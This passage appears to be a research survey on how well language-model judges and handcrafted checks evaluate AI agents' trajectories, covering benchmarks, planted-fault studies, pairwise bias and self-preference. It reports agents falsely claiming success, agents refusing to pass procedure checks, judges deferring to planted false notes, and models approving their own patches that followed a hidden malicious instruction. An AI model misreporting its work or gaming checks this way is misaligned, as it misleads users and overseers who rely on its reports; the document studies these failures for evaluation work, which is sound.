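| Successes according to | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 33 (42.3%) | 26 (33.3%) |
| GPT-4o judge | 39 (50.0%) | 41 (52.6%) |
| Official rules | 20 (25.6%) | 23 (29.5%) |

The experts ranked GPT-4o above Qwen2.5-VL, but the judge and the rules both reversed that order. The judge overcounted successes for both agents, by 15 for Qwen2.5-VL but only 6 for GPT-4o. The rules undercounted them, by 13 for GPT-4o but only 3 for Qwen2.5-VL. Both measures also reversed the order on WorkArena++, where the experts again ranked GPT-4o higher.

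With only 78 tasks, the nine-point gap in the experts' verdicts isn't strong evidence that GPT-4o is the better web agent in general. But all the scores are for the same runs, so the reversals come from the measures and not from luck in the runs. Agreement between a rule and a judge doesn't confirm a ranking, even if the two measures have opposite biases.

### Correcting a success rate with a small expert sample

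A developer who can't afford expert labels for every run can use a few to correct the judge. The GPT-4o judge passed 31.7% of all the test runs. Suppose experts label 100 of them, chosen at random, and reject ten that the judge passed while accepting five that it failed. The judge's rate is then about five points too high, and the corrected estimate is 26.7%. (The sample is hypothetical, but it matches the judge's actual error rates.)

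The corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 7.5 points. The 100 expert labels alone would give a margin of about 8.7 points, and it would take roughly 130 labels to match the corrected estimate without the judge. A judge this accurate therefore saves only about 30 expert labels. A judge that disagreed with experts less often would save many more.

Subtracting the same amount from every agent's success rate can't correct their ranking. On WebArena, the judge's success rate was 19 points too high for Qwen2.5-VL and 8 points too high for GPT-4o, so developers would need a separate sample of expert verdicts for each agent.

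The sample also has to include runs that the judge marked as failures, because any successes it missed will be among them. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) audited AgentRewardBench's expert labels in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, but they reviewed only runs that the experts had marked as successes. They considered 8 of the 30 runs failures, which is a worrying share, though with so few runs the true figure could be anywhere from 14% to 44%. Without runs marked as failures, the audit can't show whether the experts were too lenient overall or just inconsistent.

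Some of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of success. Rosset and colleagues ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and usually count an unrequested purchase as a failure. Lù and colleagues record side effects under a separate question.

### What misled the web judges

Lù and colleagues read through the GPT-4o judge's mistakes and describe four common kinds. Missing a detail of the instruction is the one behind the cart run, where the judge accepted a full cart as a purchase. In the other three:

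- The agent misreads the page. One user asked for the item in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second item in the first row but wrote that it had the right one, and the judge agreed.
- The agent claims a success that didn't happen. After several failed attempts to apply a search filter, one agent wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim, although no filter was active.
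- The agent misuses an action. One agent found the driving time that the user had asked for, then reported the task as impossible instead of giving the answer. The judge noticed that the time was on the screen and passed the run.

In the first two, the judge accepted the agent's own account. Showing the judge more of the page raised its precision only slightly. GPT-4o mini had a precision of 60.7% when it saw only the agent's reasoning and actions, 64.5% with the final screenshot added, and 62.1% with both the screenshot and the accessibility tree added. Its verdicts evidently rested mostly on what the agent did and wrote.

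The judges were far worse at spotting side effects. GPT-4o flagged nearly all the runs that had them, but more than nine in ten of its flags were false alarms. Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised fewer false alarms but missed about two-thirds of the real cases. A developer worried about unwanted purchases would do better to have a program list every order the agent placed.

### Newer judges on phone tasks

Wang and colleagues updated the comparison with 30 judges, each pairing one of six judging methods with one of five models. Nine graduate students labelled the runs, with two to four students labelling each run. The agents succeeded in 52.8% of the runs. The judges' accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%.

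Gemini 3 Flash got the best result with the simplest method, which shows the judge the run's actions and up to 48 screenshots. With GPT-5-mini, this method did as well as the most accurate of the elaborate ones while using 3,500 tokens per run instead of 21,900. Showing the judge the whole run helps because the evidence may not be on the last screen. Going from one screenshot to 48 raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points, depending on the model.

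The models made opposite kinds of mistakes. Wang and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of the five older methods misjudged. With GPT-5-mini there were 48 such runs, mostly successes that the judges had rejected, often because they relied too heavily on the final screen. With Qwen2.5-VL there were 78, including 71 failures that the judges had passed. In those failures, the agent had typically ignored a condition, such as a requirement to choose the nearest car park, or had finished only part of the task.

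Wang and colleagues also tested which statistic predicts whether a judge will rank agents correctly. Across the 30 judges, the rank correlation with ranking quality was 0.00 for precision, 0.90 for F1 and 0.87 for balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes that a judge passes and the share of failures that it rejects, which is algebraically the same as the pairwise accuracy of a pass/fail check. It was the best predictor of how closely a judge's success rates matched the human ones. Wang and colleagues computed these correlations on the same runs they used to measure the judges' accuracy, so the correlations may be somewhat lower on new data.

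When judges are combined by vote, requiring more votes can raise precision but lower pairwise accuracy. With GPT-5-mini running all six methods, precision was 90.0% and recall 93.3% when a run needed three votes to pass. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1% but cut recall to 67.4%. By the pass/fail formula, pairwise accuracy falls from about 91% to 82%.

On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks with handcrafted checks of the phone's state, Wang and colleagues compared the official checker with three judges and trained an agent on each one's verdicts. The pairwise figures are calculated from the reported rates for 205 runs.

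| Source of verdicts | Precision | Recall | Pairwise accuracy | Trained agent's best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official checker | 98.6% | 87.2% | 93% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 86.9% | 93.6% | 92% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.7% | 75.6% | 86% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 80.2% | 93.6% | 90% | 39.9% |

This checker's recall was 87.2%, compared with 55.9% for the web rules, so the weakness in AgentRewardBench is specific to those rules and not a problem with handcrafted checks in general. GPT-5-mini would choose between two attempts about as well as the checker.

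The checker also scored the trained agents, so its apparent clear win in the training results may partly reflect agents learning its quirks. Human labels for the final runs would show how much this raised the scores, if at all. GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL had the same overall accuracy, but GPT-5.2 passed fewer failed runs and produced the slightly better agent, while Qwen2.5-VL would be the better selector. The difference between the two trained agents is weak evidence because they tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

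### A stricter verifier for computer use

Rosset and colleagues built a judge called the Universal Verifier to avoid counting failed trajectories as successes. It first writes a rubric from the task alone, so that the agent's behaviour can't influence the criteria. It then rates how relevant every screenshot is to each criterion, examines the most relevant screenshots, and gives them more weight than the agent's claims. A separate step checks for side effects.

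The verifier gives a process score for how well the agent worked and an outcome verdict on whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product but is blocked by a login page gets full marks for process and fails on outcome.

Rosset and colleagues tuned the verifier over 32 rounds of experiments on 140 runs labelled by their own experts. A second set of 106 runs, labelled by outside annotators, is the fairer test. About one in six of those runs succeeded. The last column is calculated from the two error rates.

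| Judge | Model | Failures passed | Successes rejected | Kappa | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 | 80.5% |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 | 77.0% |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 60% | 12% | 0.13 | 64.0% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 | 72.5% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 40% | 12% | 0.26 | 74.0% |

Rosset and colleagues attribute the verifier's lead to its design, because giving the older judges a newer model improved their kappa only modestly. It is less clear whether design also explains the verifier's lead in choosing between attempts. The newer model closed most of that gap for WebVoyager's judge and none of it for WebJudge. The verifier also rejects so many successes that it would often give both attempts the same verdict. The set contains fewer than 20 successes, so one more or one fewer would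 change the fourth column by over five points.

The paper's main claim is that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. That is a low standard, since kappa between annotators was only 0.53 to 0.57, and the result depends on when the annotators gave their labels. They judged each run once on their own and again after seeing the verifier's reasoning, so only the first set of labels is independent of the verifier. Kappa between the verifier and the annotators was 0.39 before they saw the reasoning and 0.63 after. About 17% of the annotators' outcome verdicts changed, nearly all from success to failure. The verifier may have pointed out real faults that they had missed, or they may have deferred to it.

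Quinn and colleagues also argue that passing a failed run is a more serious error than rejecting a successful one, because it lets a broken agent into use, while a rejected success only requires a retry. On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, their improved rubric passed 11.5% of failed runs, compared with 17.3% for a generic rubric. This is a reduction of one-third, or three runs, although the abstract describes it as roughly half. Their argument holds when the judge decides whether to release an agent. In best-of-N selection, rejecting the only successful attempt is just as serious, because the program may then submit a failed one.

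### Judges of tool calls and single steps

*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) checks judges against a program instead of an expert. In each of its 3,808 tasks, an agent must call several tools, some of which need the results of others. The program scores each run against the correct sequence of calls, and the benchmark measures how closely judges match the program. On the hardest requests, all six judges scored between 77% and 82% when they didn't see the correct answer, regardless of model size.

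Showing the judges the reference answer didn't always bring them closer to the program's verdicts. It lowered agreement by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *AgentJudgeBench* suggests that these two models may have held too closely to the reference and rejected other valid sequences. But the program's verdicts may also be too narrow. When shown the answer, QwQ-32B agreed most with the program, while GPT-OSS-120B was closest to human verdicts in a separate check.

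*OSWorld-Pro* has the most detailed human labels of these studies. A language model split 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, and people checked and corrected the list. Annotators and reviewers spent more than 5,000 hours labelling agents' runs. For every step, they recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. For each yes-or-no question, the table gives the average of the F1 scores for the two answers. The human figures measure how closely a second person's answers matched the labels.

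| Question about each step | Second person | GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge is nearly as good as a person at recognising finished work but much worse at recognising progress. This matters when a search has to compare unfinished attempts, or when two failures are compared to see which got further. More reasoning made the judge worse on feasibility, because it accepted more impossible steps as feasible. People labelled 15.3% of steps infeasible, while the judge labelled 9.7% infeasible without reasoning and 5.1% with the most reasoning.

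A judge with these weaknesses is still useful for counting completed subgoals, because its total for each task was typically within 7 points of the human total and judging all the runs cost about $250.

### Judges that can inspect the environment

The judges described so far had to rely on records, but *AJ-Bench* lets a judge gather its own evidence. For file, database and office tasks, a program replays the agent's actions to recreate the final state, and the judge can then open files, run queries or click through the application. For search tasks, the judge can search the web. In the cereal task, such a judge could open the shop's order history and see that the cart run had bought nothing.

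Tools raised the average F1 of GPT-5-mini from 59.0 to 72.4 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. The gains varied widely, with GPT-5-mini improving by 31 points on presentations but by less than 2 on databases, where the record of queries and results may already show most of what happened. Letting the judge take more actions helped, but more reasoning didn't reliably help.

The paper says that judges with tools consistently beat the best models without them, which is true of DeepSeek-V3.2 but not of GPT-5-mini. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools. F1 is also a poor measure here. The benchmark is meant to have a balance of successes and failures on the file and database tasks, and a judge that passed every run would score about 67 on a balanced set. GPT-5-mini scored lower than that on file tasks without tools, at 60.4, though it may still have been better than chance at telling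 good runs from bad.

The labels for file, database and office tasks are fairly reliable, because people checked and corrected the verdicts of handcrafted scripts. For some of the search tasks, six language models voted on the label, so a model judge's agreement with those labels may partly reflect errors that models share.

Inspection also depends on a copy of the environment. Quinn and colleagues point out that an agent in real use acts on the live system, where issuing a refund to test whether it works would do harm. Reading an order history is safe, so developers could give the judge read-only access.

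### State checks that pass bad runs

A check of the final state can judge the result correctly and still pass a run in which the agent behaved unacceptably. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) re-examined runs that τ-bench had counted as successes. Depending on the model, between 27% and 78% of them contained a violation, such as breaking the company's policy or telling the customer something untrue. Disqualifying those runs changed the ranking of the models. The range is wide partly because the models fail in different ways, and the percentages also depend on how serious a violation must be to count.

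Elkoussy and Perez used rules about procedure to measure the same gap. On tasks with a fixed sequence of tool calls, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer 94.4% of the time but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of its calls. Some of those violations may be harmless, because agents often ran calls in parallel that the reference ran in sequence. But skipping or reordering a check for drug interactions would be a fault even if the final recommendation were correct.

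Qwen3.5-397B answered about half of their questions about software projects correctly, but each of those answers included at least one name or path that did not appear in anything the agent had looked up. The model had apparently remembered the projects from training. A check of the answer alone would pass these runs, even though the same agent could fail on a private project it had never seen.

An agent can also pass a rule about procedure by doing nothing. A refusal always passes the rule that every name must appear in a tool's output, because there are no names to check. When Elkoussy and Perez told agents to answer only from evidence or refuse, the larger models passed the rule more often, mostly because they refused more. Requiring the answer to name at least one file would prevent this.

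The tools can also be at fault. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) audited 34 tools from four benchmarks, all meant to change something in a simulated environment, and found that seven didn't work as described. A clinical benchmark had a related scoring problem. Its tool returns a success message to the agent for every requested change to a patient's record but, by design, never changes the record. The scoring program accepts that message as proof, so an agent passes if it sends the right request.

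A judge reading such a trajectory would probably be misled by the same message, and comparing two trajectories wouldn't help if both contained it. A program that checked the patient's record afterwards would find the problem on the first run.

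## Studies that plant known faults in trajectories

Expert labels show how often a judge is wrong, but not which feature of a trajectory caused the error. To find that out, researchers take a correct trajectory, change one thing and check whether the judge's rating drops. In the order run, for example, a program could delete the step that places the order but keep the closing message, "Your order is complete". A judge that rates the edited run as highly as the original is probably relying on the message.

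Planting a fault in an agent's run makes the edited version worse than the original, so nobody has to label which is better. For decades, software engineers have evaluated test suites by planting faults in code, and *Time to REFLECT* applies the idea to judges of research agents. However, planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than the mistakes agents make on their own.

### Nine ways to damage a trajectory

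KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, defines nine edits to a correct trajectory:

- change the value of an argument, for instance by reversing a word
- remove an argument that the tool requires
- add a meaningless argument
- replace a tool's name with another from the same trajectory
- insert a call to a tool that doesn't exist
- remove a step before the last one
- alter the result that a tool returned
- cut the trajectory off halfway
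- pad it with repeated steps

The padded version tests whether a judge prefers length for its own sake. Separate scores measure how often a judge misses invented tools and wrong arguments. But KC reports results only for ordinary text answers, not for trajectories, and these come from one small judge (Qwen2.5-7B) and ten reference answers in each of four languages.

In English, this judge preferred the original answer to the damaged one 81.5% of the time. It chose an answer padded with repeated sentences in 3 of 40 judgements in English (7.5%) and 10 of 40 in Hindi (25%). With so few judgements, the difference between the languages may be due to chance.

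The original English answers won 7 percentage points more often when they came first, but 37% of the verdicts changed when KC swapped the order. Some changes favoured the answer shown first and others the one shown second, so they mostly cancelled out in the average. A small average position bias therefore doesn't show that individual verdicts are stable.

Some of the nine edits may not introduce a real fault. A tool may ignore an extra argument, and a removed step may have been redundant. Other edits are too obvious. In KC's example, an agent looks up the weather in Paris, and reversing the city's name gives "siraP", which few agents would write.

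### What the final reply doesn't show

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) made the planted faults more realistic by running them. A script handles each refund request correctly at a simulated customer-service desk. A program then changes one of the script's actions and reruns the sequence, so every tool response after the fault is genuine. This gave 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six types of fault, and 100 clean ones. The judges are pointwise and decide whether a single run contains a fault.

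Four of the faults leave the final reply unchanged: looking up the order again instead of the refund policy, looking up the policy for an invented product, skipping the eligibility check, and refunding the wrong amount. The other two are stopping early and adding an invented promise to the reply.

Mohammadi's main measure is paired discrimination, the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of their clean originals that it flags. This difference is s − f in the pass/fail formula, which gives the last column below. The last two columns use only the 251 faulty runs whose clean originals were also in the test.

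| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hand-written rules | 67% | 0% | 0.60 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reading only the reply | 61% | 33% | 0.16 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, checking every step | 86% | 0% | 0.83 | 91% |
| Majority of three step checks | 84% | 1% | 0.81 | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, checking every step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 | 49% |

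The judge that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults of each type that left the reply unchanged. It could not have detected these faults, because it received exactly the same text for the clean original and gave the same verdict. It objected to 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds and to none of the 50 clean runs in three other scenarios, so the share of faults it flagged depended on which requests the program had planted them in. A pairwise judge that saw only the two replies would be comparing identical texts and could only guess.

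When the same model checked every step, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs, though with 100 runs the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. The model needed both to see the steps and to be told to check them. When Mohammadi showed it every step but asked only about the reply, paired discrimination on these faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69. It still caught every improper refund but only 6 of the 50 cases where the script had looked up the order again.

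Checking the agent's steps didn't lead the judge model to check the agent's reply to the customer. In one run the reply said that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, which no step supported. The judge went through all six steps and called the run clean with 92% confidence. It caught one invented sentence, an apology with a voucher, all 8 times, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. The eight rules missed every invented sentence because none of them applies to the reply.

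Mohammadi tried majority voting as a remedy. Three votes took three times as long and brought no measurable gain, because all three votes missed 32 of the 42 invented promises that the majority missed. Flagging a run if any vote did would have caught 36% of the invented promises instead of 16%, and raised false alarms from 1 to 2 in 100.

### Planted faults and an agent's own

Mohammadi also had Qwen2.5-14B handle 60 requests itself. The rules and a check of the outcome found faults in 13 runs, and in every case the agent had stopped too early. All 60 of its replies differed from the script's, so a judge reading only the reply always had a difference on which to base its verdict.

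This reversed the ranking of the two judges. The judge that read only the reply flagged 11 of the 13 faulty runs and 18 of the 47 others. The judge that checked every step flagged 6 of the faulty runs and 4 of the others. By the pass/fail formula, the reply-only judge's pairwise accuracy is 73%, compared with 58% on the planted faults, and the step-checking judge's is 69%, compared with 91%. The step-checking judge had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops, but here it passed seven runs with a kind of early stop that the program never planted, in which the agent looked up the order, did nothing more and replied as though it had resolved the issue.

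The difference between the two judges may be due to chance, since there were only 13 faulty runs, and the model was judging its own work. But the fall from 91% to 69% is a good reason not to use accuracy on planted faults to estimate accuracy in use. Planted faults show which errors a judge can detect, but its accuracy in use also depends on which errors the agent makes.

### Plan-RewardBench: natural and altered failures together

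Plan-RewardBench tests judges that really do compare trajectories. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built it from 1,171 pairs of runs by tool-using agents, in four families:

- **Planning** (484 pairs): the agent must complete a request with several parts, and sometimes the user changes it midway.
- **Error recovery** (361 pairs): a tool fails or returns nothing, and the agent must respond sensibly.
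- **Irrelevant or missing tools** (275 pairs): no tool helps, so the agent should answer directly or admit that it can't do the task.
- **Refusal** (51 pairs): the agent should refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

About 70% of the trajectories are unaltered agent runs. Language models edited another 22%, and fixed rules altered the remaining 8%. The model edits start from a good run, keep its tool calls and their results, and change only what the agent wrote, for example so that the agent ignores the user's new budget. The main results pool all three sources, so they don't show whether judges detect planted faults more easily than natural ones.

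Language models produce the labels. Three judge models score each run from 1 to 5, and the label is based on the median score. If the scores are far apart or the judges disagree about a serious fault, a further review either resolves the case or excludes it. Another model then directly compares the two runs in each pair, and the pair is kept only if that model agrees with the label.

People audited 291 pairs. Cohen's kappa between two people was 0.86 for refusal, 0.81 for irrelevant or missing tools, 0.75 for error recovery and 0.71 for planning. If they preferred each side about equally often, they agreed on 86% to 93% of pairs. This agreement shows that the question has a fairly clear answer, but it doesn't measure whether the models' labels match that answer.

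The table gives results for six of the 21 judges. The planning column averages four sets of pairs. Judges that compare trajectories received each pair in both orders, and their accuracy is the average over the two orders.

| Judge | Method | Planning | Error recovery | Irrelevant or missing tools | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | general model, compares | 74% | 74% | 64% | 56% |
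| GPT-5 | general model, compares | 64% | 69% | 70% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | general model, compares | 66% | 67% | 76% | 78% |
| RRM-32B | trained judge, compares | 69% | 67% | 61% | 60% |
| INF-ORM-70B | trained judge, scores one run | 72% | 70% | 67% | 59% |
| Skywork-V2-8B | trained judge, scores one run | 67% | 75% | 65% | 57% |

The type of judge makes little difference in planning, error recovery and missing tools, where average accuracy differs by less than 4 points between types. In the fourth family, refusal, general models average 67%, trained judges that compare two runs 60%, and trained judges that score a single run 55%. Refusal has only 51 pairs, though, so GPT-5's 85% there could easily be ten points too high or too low.

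GPT-5 scores highest on refusal and Gemini 3 Flash on missing tools. The labels came from two closely related models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, so part of each lead may reflect a tendency of related models to judge alike. Neither model leads on the hardest planning tasks, where GPT-5 scored 46% and Gemini 3 Flash 48%, against 69% for Qwen-Plus.

The definition of a worse run may explain some of those low scores. In 54% of the rejected planning runs, the main fault was redundant tool calls. An agent that looks up the same flight twice may still book the right one, so many of these pairs probably contain two successful runs, and a judge that compared only their results could not tell which was worse.

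Wang and colleagues also found that judges rewarded effort. When no tool was relevant, judges often preferred the agent that called one anyway. They tended to credit an agent for trying again after an error, even if it repeated the same call that had failed.

### Long trajectories

Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. It fell most for judges that compare two trajectories, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because they have to read both at once. The decline was smoother for judges that score one trajectory at a time.

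Grouping the runs by number of turns gives a different result. In runs with more than 30 turns, judges that compare were right 66% of the time and judges that score one run 52%, the widest gap of any group. So a long conversation doesn't by itself favour scoring. The longest inputs are also rare, since trajectories average between about 1,200 and 6,500 tokens depending on the set. The result above 32,000 tokens probably rests on few pairs, so it is more a warning than a measured limit. Wang and colleagues didn't test a remedy, such as shortening the records before comparing them.

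The Plan-RewardBench paper also checks whether a judge's score on the benchmark predicts how well it selects among an agent's attempts. An agent built on Qwen3-32B made four attempts at each task in BFCL, a test of tool use that has its own scoring program. Picking an attempt at random gave a score of 49.3%, and always picking the best one would have given 61.5%. Qwen-Plus, the best judge on Plan-RewardBench, reached 55.1%, or 48% of the possible gain over random selection. Skywork-V2 achieved 23% of that gain, and a small Llama model that had scored 51% on the benchmark achieved almost none. The benchmark therefore separates useful judges from useless ones, despite the doubts about its labels.

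### Does comparing add bias?

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, planted changes of style instead of faults. They recorded which of two chatbot answers a judge preferred, then had a model rewrite the losing answer to sound more confident, elaborate or flattering, with instructions not to change the facts. The rewritten answer then beat the other in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the two directly, and in about 9% when they scored each answer separately. The judges were four open models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters.

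The flips occurred even though these comparisons combined both presentation orders, the usual remedy for position bias. Some of the flips may be legitimate, since a clearer or more expert tone can improve an answer to an open question. There is also no neutral rewrite to show how often rewording alone reverses a verdict.

Tripathi and colleagues ran a second test in which the correct verdict was known. They gave each of 400 prompts three formatting instructions that a program could check, and asked the judges to assess only whether the answers followed them. When both answers followed all three and differed only in style, the correct verdict was a tie. Judges gave ties 85% to 93% of the time when they scored the answers separately, but only 2% to 7% of the time when they compared them. When one answer broke an instruction, both methods usually found the better one. After the researchers made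 the faulty answer sound more confident, accuracy fell sharply for comparing and barely changed for scoring.

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) report accuracy instead of flip rates. They tested the same judges on 358 ordinary pairs of chatbot answers and on 319 trap pairs, in which the worse answer looks impressive but doesn't do what the user asked. The break-even column, calculated from the four accuracies, shows how common trap pairs would have to be before scoring became the better method overall.

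| Judge | Ordinary, scoring | Ordinary, comparing | Trap, scoring | Trap, comparing | Break-even share of trap pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.7% | 88.0% | 52.4% | 36.1% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 88.6% | 95.8% | 82.8% | 77.7% | 59% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.9% | 96.1% | 78.1% | 68.0% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 93.9% | 87.8% | 85.9% | 66% |

Pairwise comparison can therefore be both more accurate and more open to bias than separate scoring, partly because it exposes small differences that separate scores hide. Suppose a correct attempt deserves 7.2 out of 10 and a wrong one 6.9, but a confident tone adds 0.5 to the judge's impression of the wrong one. If the judge rounds its scores, both attempts get a 7, while a direct comparison favours the wrong one. Without the confident tone, the scores still tie, but a direct comparison favours the correct attempt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026)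 calls it the pairwise–pointwise gap when a verdict looks decisive although the scores barely differ.

In the ordinary chatbot answers that Landesberg studied, most of the hidden differences favored the better answer, so comparing raised accuracy. Tripathi and colleagues arranged for these differences to favor the worse answer or to have no bearing on quality. Jeong and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, which leaves almost no ties. Comparing still did worse on trap pairs, so ties can't be the whole explanation. Seeing a more impressive alternative also seems to change how the judge weighs a fault.

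Neither study used agents. Attempts by a single agent at one task usually share a style, so trap pairs should be uncommon in best-of-N selection, except where a failed attempt ends with a false claim of success. They should be more common when the systems being ranked write differently, and training can make them even more common by rewarding whatever tone the judge favors. The stronger judges were also misled by fewer trap pairs. Pairwise comparison lowered GPT-4o's score by 1.9 points, or six pairs.

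### Judging separately before comparing

Jeong and colleagues read 100 wrong verdicts on trap pairs, all of which included the judge's explanation. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the worse answer's flaw but chose that answer anyway. Similarly, in 11 of its 41 misses, Mohammadi's step-checking judge named an invented promise but accepted it.

The proposed remedy, PrePair, has the judge assess each answer in writing on its own, then gives it both assessments when it compares the answers. On trap pairs, this raised accuracy from 36.1% to 54.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 68.0% to 78.1% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 85.9% to 86.2% for GPT-4o. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the two assessments with both answers in view, its accuracy rose only to 37.6%, so most of the gain came from assessing the answers separately. On MT-Bench, a set of ordinary pairs, accuracy changed by less than a point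 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o and fell by about 3 points for GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini.

The method needs one extra call per answer, and the assessments can be reused in every later comparison. For 20 attempts, it adds 20 calls to a round robin of 190 comparisons, which is a small increase. The method would therefore suit agents well, but Jeong and colleagues tested it only on text.

### Position bias and plain inconsistency

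A judge may change its verdict after a swap because it favors a position or because it is undecided, and the rate of changes can sometimes be used to distinguish the two. If a judge prefers a particular answer with probability p each time, wherever it appears, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. If it ignores the content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability q, they differ with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least 50%.

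*Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that 55.4% of text comparisons changed winner when the order of the two options was swapped, which is more than indecision alone would explain. Gemma was the worst judge, picking the option shown first in roughly 88% of its choices. The Llama and Qwen judges changed winner in less than 50% of comparisons, so either indecision or position bias could explain their results.

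Showing the judge each pair in both orders cancelled the effect of position, but it also diluted every other preference, good or bad, because pairs with conflicting verdicts became ties. The measured preference linked to model families was about three times as strong among pairs whose winner survived the swap as in the full set, so swapping can make another bias look smaller than it is.

On coding agents, *AgentLens* (2026) found only small effects of order. But it measured them in average scores, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out, as they did in KC's results.

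### Preference for a model's own work

In 2025, *Beyond the Surface* listed agent tasks among those where nobody had studied self-preference properly. *AgentLens* has since measured it on coding trajectories by GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using both models as judges. The two judges picked different winners in 23% of comparisons. In 18% of comparisons, each judge favoured the agent built on its own model family, and in 5% each favoured the agent built on the other family. If the disagreements had nothing to do with family, these two figures should be about equal.

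Replacing one judge with the other would therefore shift an agent's win rate by about 13 points, the difference between 18 and 5. Both judges still preferred the GPT-5.5 agent on average, so the choice of judge didn't change the winner here, but it could in a closer contest. Without an independent check of the outcomes, the experiment can't show which judge was wrong. *AgentLens* keeps GPT-5.4 as the judge for its leaderboard, which makes the comparisons uniform but leaves any preference for OpenAI's models in place.

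Self-preference varies in strength between models. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four judges scored conversations in which agents handled complaints. Self-preference was strongest for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, weaker for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and much weaker for GPT-5. Judges also favoured or marked down particular model families other than their own, so a judge from a third family isn't necessarily neutral.

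A model can also judge work more leniently because it appears to be its own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) presented identical actions either as the model's own or without saying whose they were, and models rated their own as safer and more correct. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a code patch that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the agent's input when the patch was presented as its own. The effect was strongest for actions the model had just generated. Developers who use one model as both agent and judge can give it the trajectories in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention who produced them, though the model might still favor a familiar style.

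### A false note to a judge with tools

A judge with tools can still be swayed by a false claim in its input. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) left the trajectory unchanged but added a false note to the judge's input, presented as the result of an earlier screening by an authority. Their judges could investigate the environment themselves, much as an agent's judge might open a shop's order history. Across four judges and five datasets, a single note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had previously got right.

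Some judges checked the facts, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Others invented evidence for the note, or stopped investigating at the first sign that it was right. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect but never removed it. An agent's own statement that it has finished the task is a similar cue, though Brown and colleagues didn't test that. Neither cue would affect a program that reads the order history and returns a pass or a fail.

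## Pairwise judges in working use

Organisations often use pairwise judges to rank agents' work when a program can't assess it. A program can check an order history, for example, but not whether project documentation is useful or a research idea deserves a laboratory test. The main evidence for the judges' rankings is that people tend to agree with them, which is weaker evidence than checking the outcome.

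### AgentLens: separate reviews, then a comparison

The company Explyt built *AgentLens* and uses it every night to test its coding assistant. Each agent works through 16 programming scenarios based on developer interviews and records of real use. It attempts each scenario twice, once with a relaxed simulated user and once with a mildly rude one, producing 32 trajectories. Programs run tests and other formal checks where they can, and a model judge reviews every trajectory on five dimensions: the end result, compliance with instructions, avoidable failures, tool use, and how pleasant the agent was to work with.

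The judge compares two agents on one dimension at a time. It receives both trajectories and the earlier review of each. The prompt tells it to rely on the reviews and to consult the trajectories only for context or to confirm a detail, such as an error message.

For avoidable failures, a handcrafted formula then decides the winner from the failures the judge finds. The judge rates each failure as low, medium or high in severity, worth 1, 3 or 7 points, and the points double if the failure recurred. Totals within 3 points of each other count as a tie. For example, if one agent falsely claims that the tests passed (7 points) and the other keeps sending a malformed command (3 points, doubled to 6), they tie.

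Jeong and colleagues' PrePair also assesses each answer separately before comparing them, and it made judges of chatbot answers harder to fool. AgentLens applies the idea to agents, but Explyt didn't test the judge without the reviews, so we don't know how much they help. A mistake in a review can also carry over into the comparison. If the review of the cart run had accepted a full cart as a purchase, the comparing judge would have been instructed not to revise that assessment.

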